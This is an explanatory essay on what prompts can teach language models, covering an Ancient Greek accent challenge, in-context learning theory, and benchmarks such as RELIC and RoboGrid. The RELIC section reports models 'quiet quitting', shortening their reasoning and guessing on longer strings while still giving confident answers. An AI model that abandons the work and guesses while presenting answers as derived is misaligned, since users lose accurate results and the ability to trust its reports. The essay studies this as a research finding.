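Filan received a little over 20 submissions, many after offering a prize of $100 and a textbook. No entry that used Opus 4.6 was correct. Most entrants either told Claude to check its work for mistakes or had it produce many answers and choose the best. Filan's impression, not based on a count, was that these entries did worse on average than giving Claude the exercise alone with extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason at length before answering.

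Opus 4.6 almost never treated accents as something to check, so its checks covered word choice instead. Choosing the best of many answers could not help with some words, because the model never produced the correct accent for them. Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the study of password-locked models, spent about $100 on a system that coordinates several copies of Opus 4.6 and has them review the work. It failed at both a high and a low compute setting.

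Asking other models to check an answer was no more reliable. One entrant got an answer from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and showed it to Claude, ChatGPT and a separate Gemini account. All three approved it as "rigorously correct", but it contained an error: it had σύμφωνα εἰσιν ("are consonants") where the second rule requires σύμφωνά εἰσιν.

Filan gave partial credit to one LessWrong user, the gears to ascension. After a failed attempt, this user learned the right answer from Filan and then got Opus 4.6 to reach it in a run that didn't seem to involve cheating. In the prompts, the user stressed how many tokens the model could use, so that it wouldn't stop early, and described the grader as "arbitrarily adversarial" and "maximally strict". This suggests that a prompt can bring out the knowledge without mentioning accents. However, the user could by then recognise a correct answer and so could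 tell which run to keep, which the other entrants had no way of doing.

At least one person thought the exercise unfair, because filling a gap normally means using a word exactly as listed. Filan replied that other exercises in the same book require students to change a word's form, for instance its case, and that Opus 4.6 did change some accents unprompted, nearly always turning ἀλλά ("but") into ἀλλὰ. The first reply is a weak defence of the test, because Claude saw only one exercise, not the book. The second is better, but Filan's own explanation weakens it. In real text ἀλλά nearly always has another word after it, so the model may have written the grave from habit without considering whether the task allowed changes. Misreading the task may therefore explain part of the original failure. It explains less of the later ones, because the day after announcing the challenge Filan added that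 the aim was Greek without any errors, and entrants could have told the model this.

### Opus 4.7 solves it at the first try

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 just over a week after the challenge began. Filan first tried it without adaptive thinking, a setting that lets the model write a chain of thought when it judges a task to be hard. It failed, and Filan assumed that the challenge still stood. With the setting on, Opus 4.7 got the plain exercise right at the first attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro also solved it at the first attempt, with a slightly reformatted word list. Filan retired the challenge and promised $50 to the first person to solve it with Opus 4.7, although the rules had specified 4.6.

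Filan offers two guesses about the improvement. The first is tokenisation: Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently from 4.6 and uses more of them, which might have made accents easier to reason about. A reader, Rob Kopel, tested this by running Greek phrases from the exercise through both tokenisers and found that they split the Greek in essentially the same way. Both cut ἐστίν into ἐ, στ, ί and ν, for example. The only clear difference was in the blank, written as three underscores, which is one token for Opus 4.7 and two for 4.6. Kopel's output marks some tokens as hidden, so the comparison is incomplete, and Kopel doesn't read Ancient Greek.

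There are stronger reasons to doubt the tokenisation theory. Opus 4.6 wrote every accent correctly when translating from English, even with the old tokeniser, and Opus 4.7 failed without adaptive thinking, even with the new one. At most, the new tokeniser might have made accents easier to notice while checking.

Filan's other guess is that Opus 4.7 is more capable overall. The success of GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from a different company, fits this guess better. So does Filan's observation that Opus 4.7 notices wrong vowel-length marks in Latin, which 4.6 never did, though Filan thinks tokenisation might explain that too. But greater capability would fit almost any improvement, and it doesn't explain why a model that knew the rules failed to use them. Thinking time alone doesn't explain the difference either, since Opus 4.6 got the exercise wrong with extended thinking on.

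A third possible explanation, which Filan suggests, is that the exercise made Opus 4.6 write like an English speaker learning Greek, who would find accents hard, while translation made it write like someone fluent in the language. This would explain why the results of the two tasks differed so much, and perhaps why more checking made the answers worse. Filan admits not knowing how to prove or disprove it. One entrant told the model that it was a lecturer in Ancient Greek whose students trusted it, and it still got the accents wrong. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the lecturer was preparing answers for beginners, so the prompt still described a classroom setting.

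### A hint needs someone who knows the error

In the A::B contest, people could tell whether an answer was correct because they had all the rules, and a short program could check as many attempts as they wanted. When a model dropped a symbol or applied the wrong rule, they could see the mistake in its written steps and change the prompt to prevent it. That is why the final prompts have numbered symbols and warnings about when a swap is allowed.

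The Greek entrants could not rely on such feedback. Filan told them whether a submission had failed, but asked them not to use those verdicts to guide Claude, because the contest imitated a situation in which nobody would have them. An entrant could see nothing wrong with σύμφωνον ἐστιν and so had no reason to mention accents. Filan could get the right answer from the same model because Filan knew to ask about accents.

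The money may explain some of the difference, since $10,000 attracts more effort than $100 and a textbook, but it's unlikely to explain all of it. Greenblatt's system had plenty of computation, and more checking of the same kind would probably still have missed the accents.

This limits what a correction in a conversation can do. "Check the accents before ἐστιν" is a useful hint, but the person giving it has to know Greek already. Someone who doesn't can only write "check your work", which seems to have done more harm than good here.

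A user can sometimes get around this by changing the task. Filan thinks entrants would have had a decent chance if they had asked Claude to fill the gaps, translate the passage into English, translate it back into Greek, and copy the accents from the result. As far as Filan knows, nobody tried it. The method requires no knowledge of Greek, but entrants would have had little reason beforehand to expect it to work better than asking Claude to check its answers.

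## What theory says a prompt can and cannot do

Someone found a winning prompt in the A::B contest, which showed that one existed. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no such prompt exists, since the next one might work. Theorists have therefore tried to prove which tasks a prompt can teach. Some prove that a prompt can make a transformer compute anything, while others find that prompts cannot teach a completely new task. These results conflict much less than they seem to, because the proofs are about different models.

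### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed an influential account in which the prompt is evidence about which task the model is facing. A 2023 survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, credits it as the first to do so. In the paper's main example, the prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". Short biographies in the training text tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to work out what sort of document it is reading, and the same ability lets it work out what the demonstrations have in common.

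In symbols, the model's prediction is an average over all the tasks it considers possible:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, p(task | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | task) × p(task). A task is therefore more probable given the prompt if it fits the prompt well and if it was common in training.

Suppose the right task has a single rival that was a million times more common in the training text, but each demonstration is ten times likelier under the right task. If the demonstrations are independent, the odds in favour of the right task after n of them are

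odds = (1 / 1,000,000) × 10ⁿ

Suppose the odds that a model has identified the right task start at one in a million, and each demonstration multiplies them by ten. Three demonstrations bring the odds to one in a thousand, six make them even, and eight make them 100 to 1. This would explain how a few demonstrations can raise a score sharply. Picking out one task in a million takes only about 20 bits of information, far less than describing most skills from scratch.

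If the right task is not among the candidates, its prior odds are zero, and multiplying them by 10ⁿ leaves them at zero. Further demonstrations only raise the probability of whichever candidate fits them best. Xie and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that the prompt's task belongs to the family of tasks that generated the training text.

The proof by Xie and colleagues addresses a different difficulty, that prompts are unlike ordinary text. A prompt may follow "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi", which a real biography seldom does. They proved that the model's error still falls to the lowest possible level as demonstrations are added, provided each demonstration does more to distinguish the right task from the alternatives than the unusual format does to obscure it. They also trained small models on artificial text generated from hidden tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and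 length of the demonstrations, and the models' ability to learn from them depended on the hidden tasks in the training text.

The Bayesian account is vague about what counts as a task. If the candidate tasks are narrow, like "give the person's nationality", no prompt can teach a new grammar. But training text also includes rulebooks, puzzles and textbooks with worked examples, so "apply whatever rules are on the page" may be a candidate too. A new grammar would then be another input to a task the model had already learned. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) describes Hahn and Goyal (2023) as treating the training tasks as open-ended and built from smaller parts, which allows for this possibility. The Bayesian account is compatible with both narrow and broad tasks, so it can't by itself settle how much a prompt can teach.

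### When an optimal prompt exists

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) examines when a prompt can make a model predict a task as well as the best possible predictor. For an ideal Bayesian model, such a prompt always exists if the target is a single task that had some probability in training, though the prompt may have to be long. It may not exist if the target is a mixture of tasks or requires behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture.

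They tested this on coin flips, where they could calculate the best possible prediction. They trained small networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias, all equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for this training data gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

The researchers then tried to adapt the networks to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. An ordinary prompt here is a run of flips. With one head in six flips the formula gives 25%, and with none it gives 12.5%, so six flips can't produce exactly 20%. The researchers tried every possible run of six, and none gave optimal predictions. A longer run would do much better. With 199 heads in 998 flips, the formula gives exactly 20%, and a few more flips would hardly change that.

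A soft prompt of length six did reach the optimum. A soft prompt is a sequence of input vectors, found by optimisation, that replaces words in a prompt. Every token enters a model as a vector, a list of numbers, but a soft prompt can use vectors that match no token. It can therefore put a model into states that ordinary text of the same length can't, which also makes it useful for measuring hidden abilities.

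The other target was an equal mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Suppose a sequence starts with six heads in ten flips. The 80% coin is then 16 times as likely as the other, so the best prediction for the next flip is about 76% heads. The formula the networks had learned gives only 58%. Adding flips to the prompt doesn't solve this, because more flips narrow the network's estimate towards a single bias, while the task requires it to weigh exactly two. Soft prompts improved the predictions but fell short of the optimum, even with 25 vectors instead of six. Fine-tuning all the weights reached the optimum. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights, also reached it when the researchers applied it to the transformer.

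Someone teaching a model a grammar usually has one task in mind, so the condition about new behaviour matters more to them than the one about mixtures. It is also harder to apply. A coin bias that never came up in training does not count as new, because the network's general formula covers it. Genewein and colleagues admit that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially new for a frontier model, whose training distribution nobody knows exactly.

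### What a prefix does to attention

The Bayesian account treats the model as an ideal reasoner and doesn't describe how it works inside. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked at attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In each layer, every token receives a weighted mix of information from the tokens it can read, with weights that add up to 100%. Matrices set during training determine these weights.

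A prompt placed before the user's question adds tokens that compete for attention. If they take a share a of a token's attention, the rest shrinks evenly:

new attention to a content token = old attention × (1 − a)

Suppose a token in the question gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three others. A prefix that takes half leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%. The ratio is still 6 to 3 to 1, and no choice of prefix can change it. The layer's output becomes

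new output = a × (contribution of the prefix) + (1 − a) × old output

A prefix of one token can only push the output in one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the question. A longer prefix offers more directions. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it can change the model's weight matrices and so reorder what each token attends to.

The researchers tested the consequences with prefix-tuning, which optimises vectors at the start of every layer, not just at the input. Any text prompt can be rewritten as such a prefix, so a text prompt in the same position can't do anything that prefix-tuning can't. They trained tiny transformers on lists of digits, then used prefix-tuning to try to get new behaviour from them. Some models had learned only to sort in ascending order, while others had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number,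 and adding two.

| Tasks in training | Target task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% | 85% |
| All four | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High |
| All four | Ascending sort, then add one | 93% | Not reported |
| All four | Replace each number with how often it occurs | 0–1% | 92% |

The first model had learned to pick the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not make it pick the largest first, as sorting in descending order requires. A transformer needs only two layers to count occurrences, but the task requires an attention pattern that the four training tasks had not produced. A four-layer model learned to count with LoRA, using exactly as many trainable numbers as a prefix that scored 0%, so the prefix did not fail because it was too small. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts can bring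 out trained skills, and sometimes combine them, but can't teach completely new ones.

The argument about ratios is exact only within one layer. By the next layer, the prefix has already shifted the tokens' representations, so their attention to one another can change, though less freely than under fine-tuning. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly altered attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes altered them more, but the prefix-tuned models still performed badly. These findings are compatible with the single-layer result. The proof also doesn't necessarily cover text placed after the content, such as an instruction at the end of a long document.

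Petrov and colleagues mostly studied toy problems, and they left open how far the limits apply to large models. They predicted that in-context learning would fail at translating into a language the model had never seen, even with many translated pairs in the prompt. Claude's success with Lattice is consistent with their work, because Lattice resembles Rust, and using it mostly requires combining skills the model already has in new ways.

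### Transformers that can be prompted to do anything

Other theorists have proved that prompts can be very powerful, and Petrov, Torr and Bibi's own paper includes a result of this kind. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the question and answer are each a single token. There are 27 ways (3³) to assign answers to the three questions. A prompt of one ordinary token can select at most three of them, but a single soft token can select any of the 27 if the transformer's weights are built to use its vector as a table of answers.

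Petrov and two co-authors proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. For functions that turn one sequence into another, they used a transformer whose number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length. They also bounded the prefix length needed for a given precision.

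Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a similar result for prompts made of tokens. They constructed one transformer of fixed size that, given the right prompt, can compute any function a computer program can compute. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The program consists of instructions such as "move one cell left", "write 1" and "if this cell is 0, go to instruction 12". The transformer carries them out one by one, recording each step in its chain of thought so that it can work out the machine's current state. It cannot have memorised the answers, since it is finite and there are infinitely many such functions.

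These theorems prove that some transformer exists that can compute any function in the class when given the right prompt. They don't prove that Claude or GPT-6 is such a transformer. Qiu and colleagues chose their weights so that the transformer would act as an interpreter for programs, whereas training chooses weights that predict text. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that nothing guarantees training will find the weights that earlier universality proofs rely on, or even come close. Some transformers certainly can't be prompted to compute every function in the class. Petrov and colleagues noted in 2023 that if a layer multiplies everything passing through it by zero, no prefix can recover the lost information.

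Hsu and Lai avoided specially chosen weights by using random ones. They proved that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can almost certainly approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt. Their prompt stores n points x₁ to xₙ at which the function's values y₁ to yₙ are already known, at least approximately. For a new input x, attention then comes close to computing a weighted average of the known values:

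prediction = (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

A point's weight is large near x and falls to almost zero with distance, at a rate set by h. More points give a better approximation.

This theorem gives little reason to expect the same from a typed explanation. The prompt's vectors come from solving equations that involve the network's own weights, and they need not correspond to any words. Nearly all the knowledge is in the prompt, because whoever makes it must already have the function's values at many points, and the network just averages them. The theorem therefore shows how much information a prompt can hold, not how well a model can learn a procedure from a description.

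A trained model is probably somewhere between the random network and the perfect interpreter. The A::B entries were in effect programs in English, and Claude 3 Opus ran them much more reliably than Claude 3 Sonnet did. The existence proofs don't establish how good an interpreter a given model is, so it has to be measured.

### Limits on prompts made of ordinary text

Soft prompts are more flexible than words, so results about them can mislead ordinary users. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) lists the use of prompts to approximate discrete functions as an unexplored question. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits on prompts made of ordinary tokens.

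Given a transformer, some questions and the desired answers, deciding whether there is a prompt of reasonable length that works is an NP-complete problem, even with only one question. No method can solve all such problems efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the hardest cases, so useful prompts may still be easy to find. The A::B entrants needed only two days.

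Another limit is that there are far too few short prompts to make every long answer likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of twenty tokens. Yu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed transformer, a prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the average loss per token once the answer is long enough, because the prompt's influence fades. But this may matter little when an answer needs steering only at the start, for instance towards the right method.

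Very long prompts have the opposite problem. As the prompt grows relative to the question and answer, the question has less influence on the output. Eventually the transformer gives an answer nearly the same probability after any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. The proof doesn't give the prompt length at which this happens in a commercial model, so a user can't use it to judge whether a 300-page manual is too long.

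Yu and colleagues also asked when a prompt that works on N test cases will work on new ones. In the worst case, N must be much larger than the number of tokens in the prompt. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires about 945,000 test cases to guarantee with 95% confidence that the success rate on new cases is within ten percentage points of the measured one. It requires so many because the guarantee covers every possible prompt, including one that an optimiser chose because it happened to suit those N cases. A user who writes down the rules of a grammar and then tests the prompt on fresh strings has not fitted the prompt to the test, so a few hundred strings will give a good estimate of its success rate.

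### How much a model can compute in one pass

Even when a prompt describes a task perfectly, the task can require more computation than a model can do at once. A model produces each token in a single pass through its layers, and the number of layers is the same however hard the question is. If a task needs a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, a model that must answer immediately won't have enough layers to complete them.

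The standard example is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any digit changes the answer, so the model must take every digit into account. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Hahn that transformers without a chain of thought cannot compute parity. The proof concerns idealised transformers and strings of unlimited length, so a real model can still get short strings right.

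Writing out the steps makes the task easy. For the string 1101, the model can write "odd, even, even, odd", one word for each digit. Each word depends only on the previous word and the next digit, so the model can easily compute it in one pass. More generally, a transformer can solve a wider range of problems when it writes more steps. For a computation that takes a conventional machine t steps, Qiu and colleagues' transformer needs a chain of thought whose length is at most proportional to t log t.

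Telling a model to keep a running tally therefore helps it compute parity, while a clearer explanation of parity would not. The same applies to checking a string against a grammar, where the work grows with the length of the string. A prompt can greatly improve performance this way without teaching the model anything new about the task. Such instructions help less now that many models reason without being told to.

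Giving a model room to write out its steps is not enough by itself, as ChatGPT's eight-step attempt at the MIU puzzle showed. Qiu and colleagues' transformer never makes a mistake because their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real models do. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete the 36 steps of the longest twelve-symbol A::B puzzle about 70% of the time, and a 100-step puzzle about 37% of the time.

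### Tests on small models

If a model is small, researchers can choose its training data themselves and so be sure which tasks are new to it. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, did this with a transformer of only 9.5 million weights. Each prompt contained a series of inputs with a function's value at each, followed by a new input, and the model, which never saw text, had to predict the function's value there.

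In one experiment, the training functions were linear with 20 coefficients. In half of them all the coefficients were nonzero, and in the other half only two were. The trained model identified the type of function from the examples and predicted about as well as models trained on that type alone. The particular functions were new to it, so it was choosing a familiar type of function and fitting it to new data, rather than only recalling old answers, much as the Bayesian account describes.

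It did badly outside the familiar types. A model trained on straight lines and sine waves could fit either, but made erratic predictions when the examples came from a weighted sum of the two, unless one of them dominated. It also failed on waves with frequencies far from those common in training. In the sorting experiment, a prefix did get a model to combine sorting with adding one, but that model could do one task and then the other, and an optimiser had found the prefix. Evidently, a model that has the parts of a skill may not combine them when given only examples.

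Later tests of this kind had similar results. In *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the function z = ax + by, where each choice of a and b is a separate task. Two demonstrations are generally enough to work out a and b. For example, if z is 8 when x = 1 and y = 2, and 7 when x = 2 and y = 1, then a must be 2 and b must be 3. The model could solve tasks it had partly learned but did not extrapolate to unseen ones, even though its internal states distinguished the unseen tasks from one another.

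Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that a GPT-2 model struggled with mathematical functions outside its training. It behaved as if it were adjusting a familiar type of function to fit the examples. Picking up arbitrary new labels from a prompt can look like learning a new task, but in the same study this ability appeared only when the test data otherwise resembled the training data, so it may not be evidence of such learning.

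More varied training seems to improve in-context learning. Shinto and colleagues found this with a wider range of training tasks, and Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023 that a transformer's success on unseen regression problems depended on the diversity of its training problems. Large language models train on far more varied material than these small models, so we can't assume they fail where the small models do. Yadlowsky and colleagues left open whether their findings hold for language. They tried to train a version of their model that used tokens, but couldn't get it to learn well.

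Unlike large models, the small models also could not be told the rule in words or use a chain of thought to work it out. A current model that reads "z is twice x plus three times y" only has to do arithmetic, even if those coefficients never appeared together in its training data. Following a long list of unfamiliar rules is a much harder test of the same ability, and none of these experiments included one.

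## Experiments in which the model is given a formal grammar's rules

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers put every rule of an invented grammar into the prompt, sometimes thousands of them. They then asked a model to judge whether a string belonged to the language, translate a sentence or write a program. The prompt contained everything the task required. The best models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all of them got worse as the task grew.

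### Checking a string with a chart

It is easy to see that "aabb" has equal runs of a's and b's. A grammar with hundreds of rules needs a systematic method, and the usual one is chart parsing. The common version requires each rule to turn a symbol into either two symbols or one letter. In that form, the two-rule grammar for "aabb" becomes:

- S becomes A B
- S becomes A T
- T becomes S B
- A becomes "a"
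- B becomes "b"

T is an extra symbol that produces a string of the language followed by one more "b", so "A T" produces the same strings as the earlier "a S b".

The parser takes every stretch of the string, shortest first, and records which symbols can produce it. For a stretch of two or more letters, it tries every way to split it in two and looks for a rule that combines a symbol recorded for the left part with one recorded for the right.

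| Stretch | Possible cuts | Symbols that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Each `a` | None | A |
| Each `b` | None | B |
| Letters 1–2, `aa` | A + A | None |
| Letters 2–3, `ab` | A + B | S |
| Letters 3–4, `bb` | B + B | None |
| Letters 1–3, `aab` | A + S, nothing + B | None |
| Letters 2–4, `abb` | A + nothing, S + B | T |
| Letters 1–4, `aabb` | A + T, nothing + nothing, nothing + B | S |

The last row contains S, so "aabb" belongs to the language. If it didn't contain S, the string would not belong, because the parser has tried every possibility.

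Each cut involves three positions: the start of the stretch, the cut itself and the end. The number of cuts therefore grows with the cube of the string's length. For a string of n symbols it is (n³ − n) / 6, which comes to 10 for "aabb" and 20,825 for a string of 50 symbols. A simple parser compares each cut with every two-symbol rule, so

comparisons = number of two-symbol rules × (n³ − n) / 6

For "aabb" with three such rules, this gives 30, and for 50 symbols with 500 rules, about 10 million. Doubling the number of rules doubles the work, while doubling the length of the string multiplies it by about eight. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) describes an indirect method that lowers the exponent on string length from 3 to 2.81, which makes little difference for strings this short.

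### RELIC

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can use a grammar's rules, given in the prompt, to decide whether the grammar produces a string. They generated 200 random grammars, each with fewer than 500 rules that turn a symbol into two symbols and fewer than 500 that turn a symbol into a single made-up word, such as "t43". For each grammar and each length from 1 to 50 words, they aimed for ten strings that the grammar produces and ten that it doesn't. The prompt explained the task and listed the rules, but gave no worked examples. The model could reason freely before answering "Yes" or "No".

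The researchers ran the OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025. They averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of string, so a model that always answered "No" would score 50%. The reasoning model o3 did best, with 70.4%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Three small open models did no better than chance, scoring between 47.9% and 48.8%.

These averages combine easy and hard cases. Some models were highly accurate on small grammars, but every model fell to about chance as the number of two-symbol rules approached 500. Accuracy also dropped quickly as the strings got longer, most sharply between 5 and 15 words, depending on the model. The prompts were far shorter than the models' context windows, so lack of room did not cause these failures. The task is hard because the model can't tell in advance which rules it will need, or in what order.

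In one successful answer, GPT-4.1-mini had to judge whether the grammar could produce the string "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4". It found the rule "S becomes NT5 NT2" and listed the four places to cut the string. It then worked out that NT2 could produce the last word and that NT5 could produce the first four, by applying "NT5 becomes NT0 NT5" three times. The prompt supplied the rules but no parsing method, which the model most likely learned in training. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that success on RELIC doesn't show that a model can devise such a method itself.

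The test was also easier than it could have been, because the incorrect strings were random sequences of words, and many of them looked nothing like the correct ones. The researchers wrote code to make incorrect strings by slightly editing correct ones, but left these out because the models were already doing so badly.

### Giving up as the strings get longer

A chain of thought gives a model room for the extra steps, but the model has to use it. Petty and colleagues estimate that a model that solves every case must write reasoning that grows at least in proportion to the size of the grammar times the string's length to the power 1.7. A string of 50 words would need about 50 times as much reasoning as a string of 5. The models' reasoning got longer at first as the strings did, but it peaked at about a tenth of the allowed length, on fairly short strings, and then got shorter.

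The researchers had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. The share of answers that tried to derive the string from the rules, or to prove that this was impossible, peaked on short strings and fell quickly as the strings got longer. On longer strings the models guessed instead, for example by assuming that a long string is probably in the language. GPT-5's labels matched the majority human judgment on 83% of 62 sample answers, which is accurate enough to show a broad trend.

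OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers could see only how many tokens these models used. The token counts showed the same early peak, and the researchers concluded that these models must also have begun to guess, which they call "quiet quitting". The token counts alone don't prove this, because the estimate of the reasoning required is for the hardest strings, and a random string can be easy to reject, for instance if no sentence in the language can start with its first word. But the models' accuracy did not stay well above chance, as it would have if they had been finding valid shortcuts.

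A correct answer can also be a guess, and with only two possible answers, a model will often be right by accident. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly rejected one string, but its reason was that the string did not contain the word "t27". That word wasn't in the grammar, so its presence would have been a reason to reject the string.

A better prompt might help when a model stops early with room left to continue. The winning A::B prompts made the model go through a string pair by pair, and a prompt could likewise tell a model to fill in a chart. Petty and colleagues suggest that such explicit guidance might improve the scores, but they did not test it. Filling in a chart would be most practical for short strings. A 10-word string has 165 cuts, which a model could write out. A 50-word string has 20,825 cuts, which would take over 200,000 tokens to write out at ten tokens per cut, before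 the model compared them with the rules.

The researchers also checked whether small models failed because they had misunderstood the prompt. They fine-tuned two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, on part of the data from 100 of the grammars, pairing the usual prompt with the correct answer. Over five training runs for each model, accuracy did not change significantly. Training should easily have corrected a simple misunderstanding, so the models probably lacked the ability to parse. However, the training answers contained no reasoning, so the models were trained to answer at once, and a single pass allows too little computation for long strings. Training on complete derivations might have worked better.

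### Translating with thousands of rules

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) asked newer models to translate sentences using a synchronous grammar, which describes two languages at once by giving each rule a version for each language. For example, a rule for verb phrases can put the verb before its object in one language and after it in the other. Other rules pair up words, such as the invented adjectives "rutsal" and "bodnodfuwtad". The prompt contained the whole grammar and one sentence to translate, and an answer counted only if every word was correct and in the right place.

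OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, did very well with small grammars:

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 57.5% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 1.3% |

Translation requires much less searching than RELIC, so GPT-5's 91.2% with 837 rules is less of an advance than it may seem beside RELIC, where every model was near chance with fewer rules. In the translation task, every sentence is known to be correct, and the grammars follow the regular structure of human languages. The larger grammars seem to differ from the smaller ones mainly in vocabulary. GPT-5's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the target language, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. These fit this explanation because they are mostly failures to look something up in a long list.

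The figure for the largest grammar is uncertain, because GPT-5 scored only 21.2% in another experiment in the same study with the same two word orders and 8,026 rules. The score fell steeply in both experiments, but by different amounts.

GPT-5's score also fell as sentences got longer, from 95.0% at about 5 words to 73.4% at about 36. Small errors that add up, as in the earlier A::B calculation, could explain nearly all of this drop, since a 1% error rate per word would give scores of about 95% and 70%. The comparison is rough because the scores average over grammars of very different sizes, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-5 stopped attempting the task on longer sentences.

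In the same study, changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference to performance. With the smallest grammars, GPT-5 scored 98.3% even when the object came first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. A model that relied on patterns from familiar languages should have struggled, so GPT-5 was evidently following the stated order.

The target language's alphabet affected scores much more. Scores were lower with Cyrillic letters than with Latin ones, and lower still with Hebrew letters. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, GPT-5 got nothing right, whatever the size of the grammar. The rules were equally complex in each case, so the difficulty was probably in copying unfamiliar sequences of characters.

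GPT-5 also appeared to do badly when verbs had to change form to agree with their subjects, scoring 40–45% even with the smallest grammars. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-5-mini, which is much weaker with large grammars, scored almost the same. When only the source language marked agreement, the two models' scores were identical at four grammar sizes. This suggests that something in the test items or the grading lowered both models' scores.

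### RoboGrid

Writing in an unfamiliar language can be harder than recognising it, because the writer has to get the meaning right as well as the form. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) tested this with RoboGrid, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up objects. The prompt contains the grammar of a new programming language for the robot and English instructions, such as "Repeat 3 times: turn left", which the model must translate into a program in that language.

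The researchers marked each program in three ways:

- Validity: the program obeys the grammar.
- Behaviour: the program leaves the robot in the same final state as the correct program does.
- Structure: the program has exactly the same parts, nested in the same way, as the correct program.

In the main test, the programs had up to ten levels of nesting, with loops and conditions inside other loops and conditions. Invented words such as "v_takv" replaced keywords such as "repeat". Each model wrote 200 programs, with these results:

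| Model | Valid | Correct behaviour | Correct structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0% | 34.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Mimo-V2-flash | 21.5% | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 60.5% | 6.0% |

GPT-5-mini's valid programs usually got the robot to the right place, although Li and colleagues describe the model's last score as a severe collapse in meaning. The structural measure counts a program as wrong if it repeats an action 19 times when the instructions specify "(4 times 4) plus 3". The prompt required an exact structural match, so the penalty is fair, but many users would still be happy with such a program.

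The behavioural measure may score models too highly. In the paper's printed examples, the robot starts with an empty inventory, so commands that depend on it holding a key may never run, and mistakes in them would go unnoticed. It is also odd that GPT-5.2 did poorly compared with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The difference may reflect how long each model reasoned more than how capable it was.

The models scored much higher when the researchers gave them only a final position and inventory to reach and let them choose any program that worked. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote valid programs every time and reached the goal in 96.5% of cases. GPT-5.2 reached it in 60.0%. These models could evidently use the new language when they could keep their programs simple.

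Li and colleagues measured the effect of nesting on only one model, Xiaomi's Mimo-V2-flash. With two levels of nesting, 42.0% of its programs were valid and 39.0% had the correct structure. With twenty levels, the figures were 10.0% and 0.5%. More deeply nested programs also tend to be longer, so the fall may be partly due to length. Even with two levels, only 9.5% of programs were valid when the model did not use a chain of thought. Adding one, two or five worked examples to the prompt did not improve results on programs with ten levels.

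### The effect of familiar keywords

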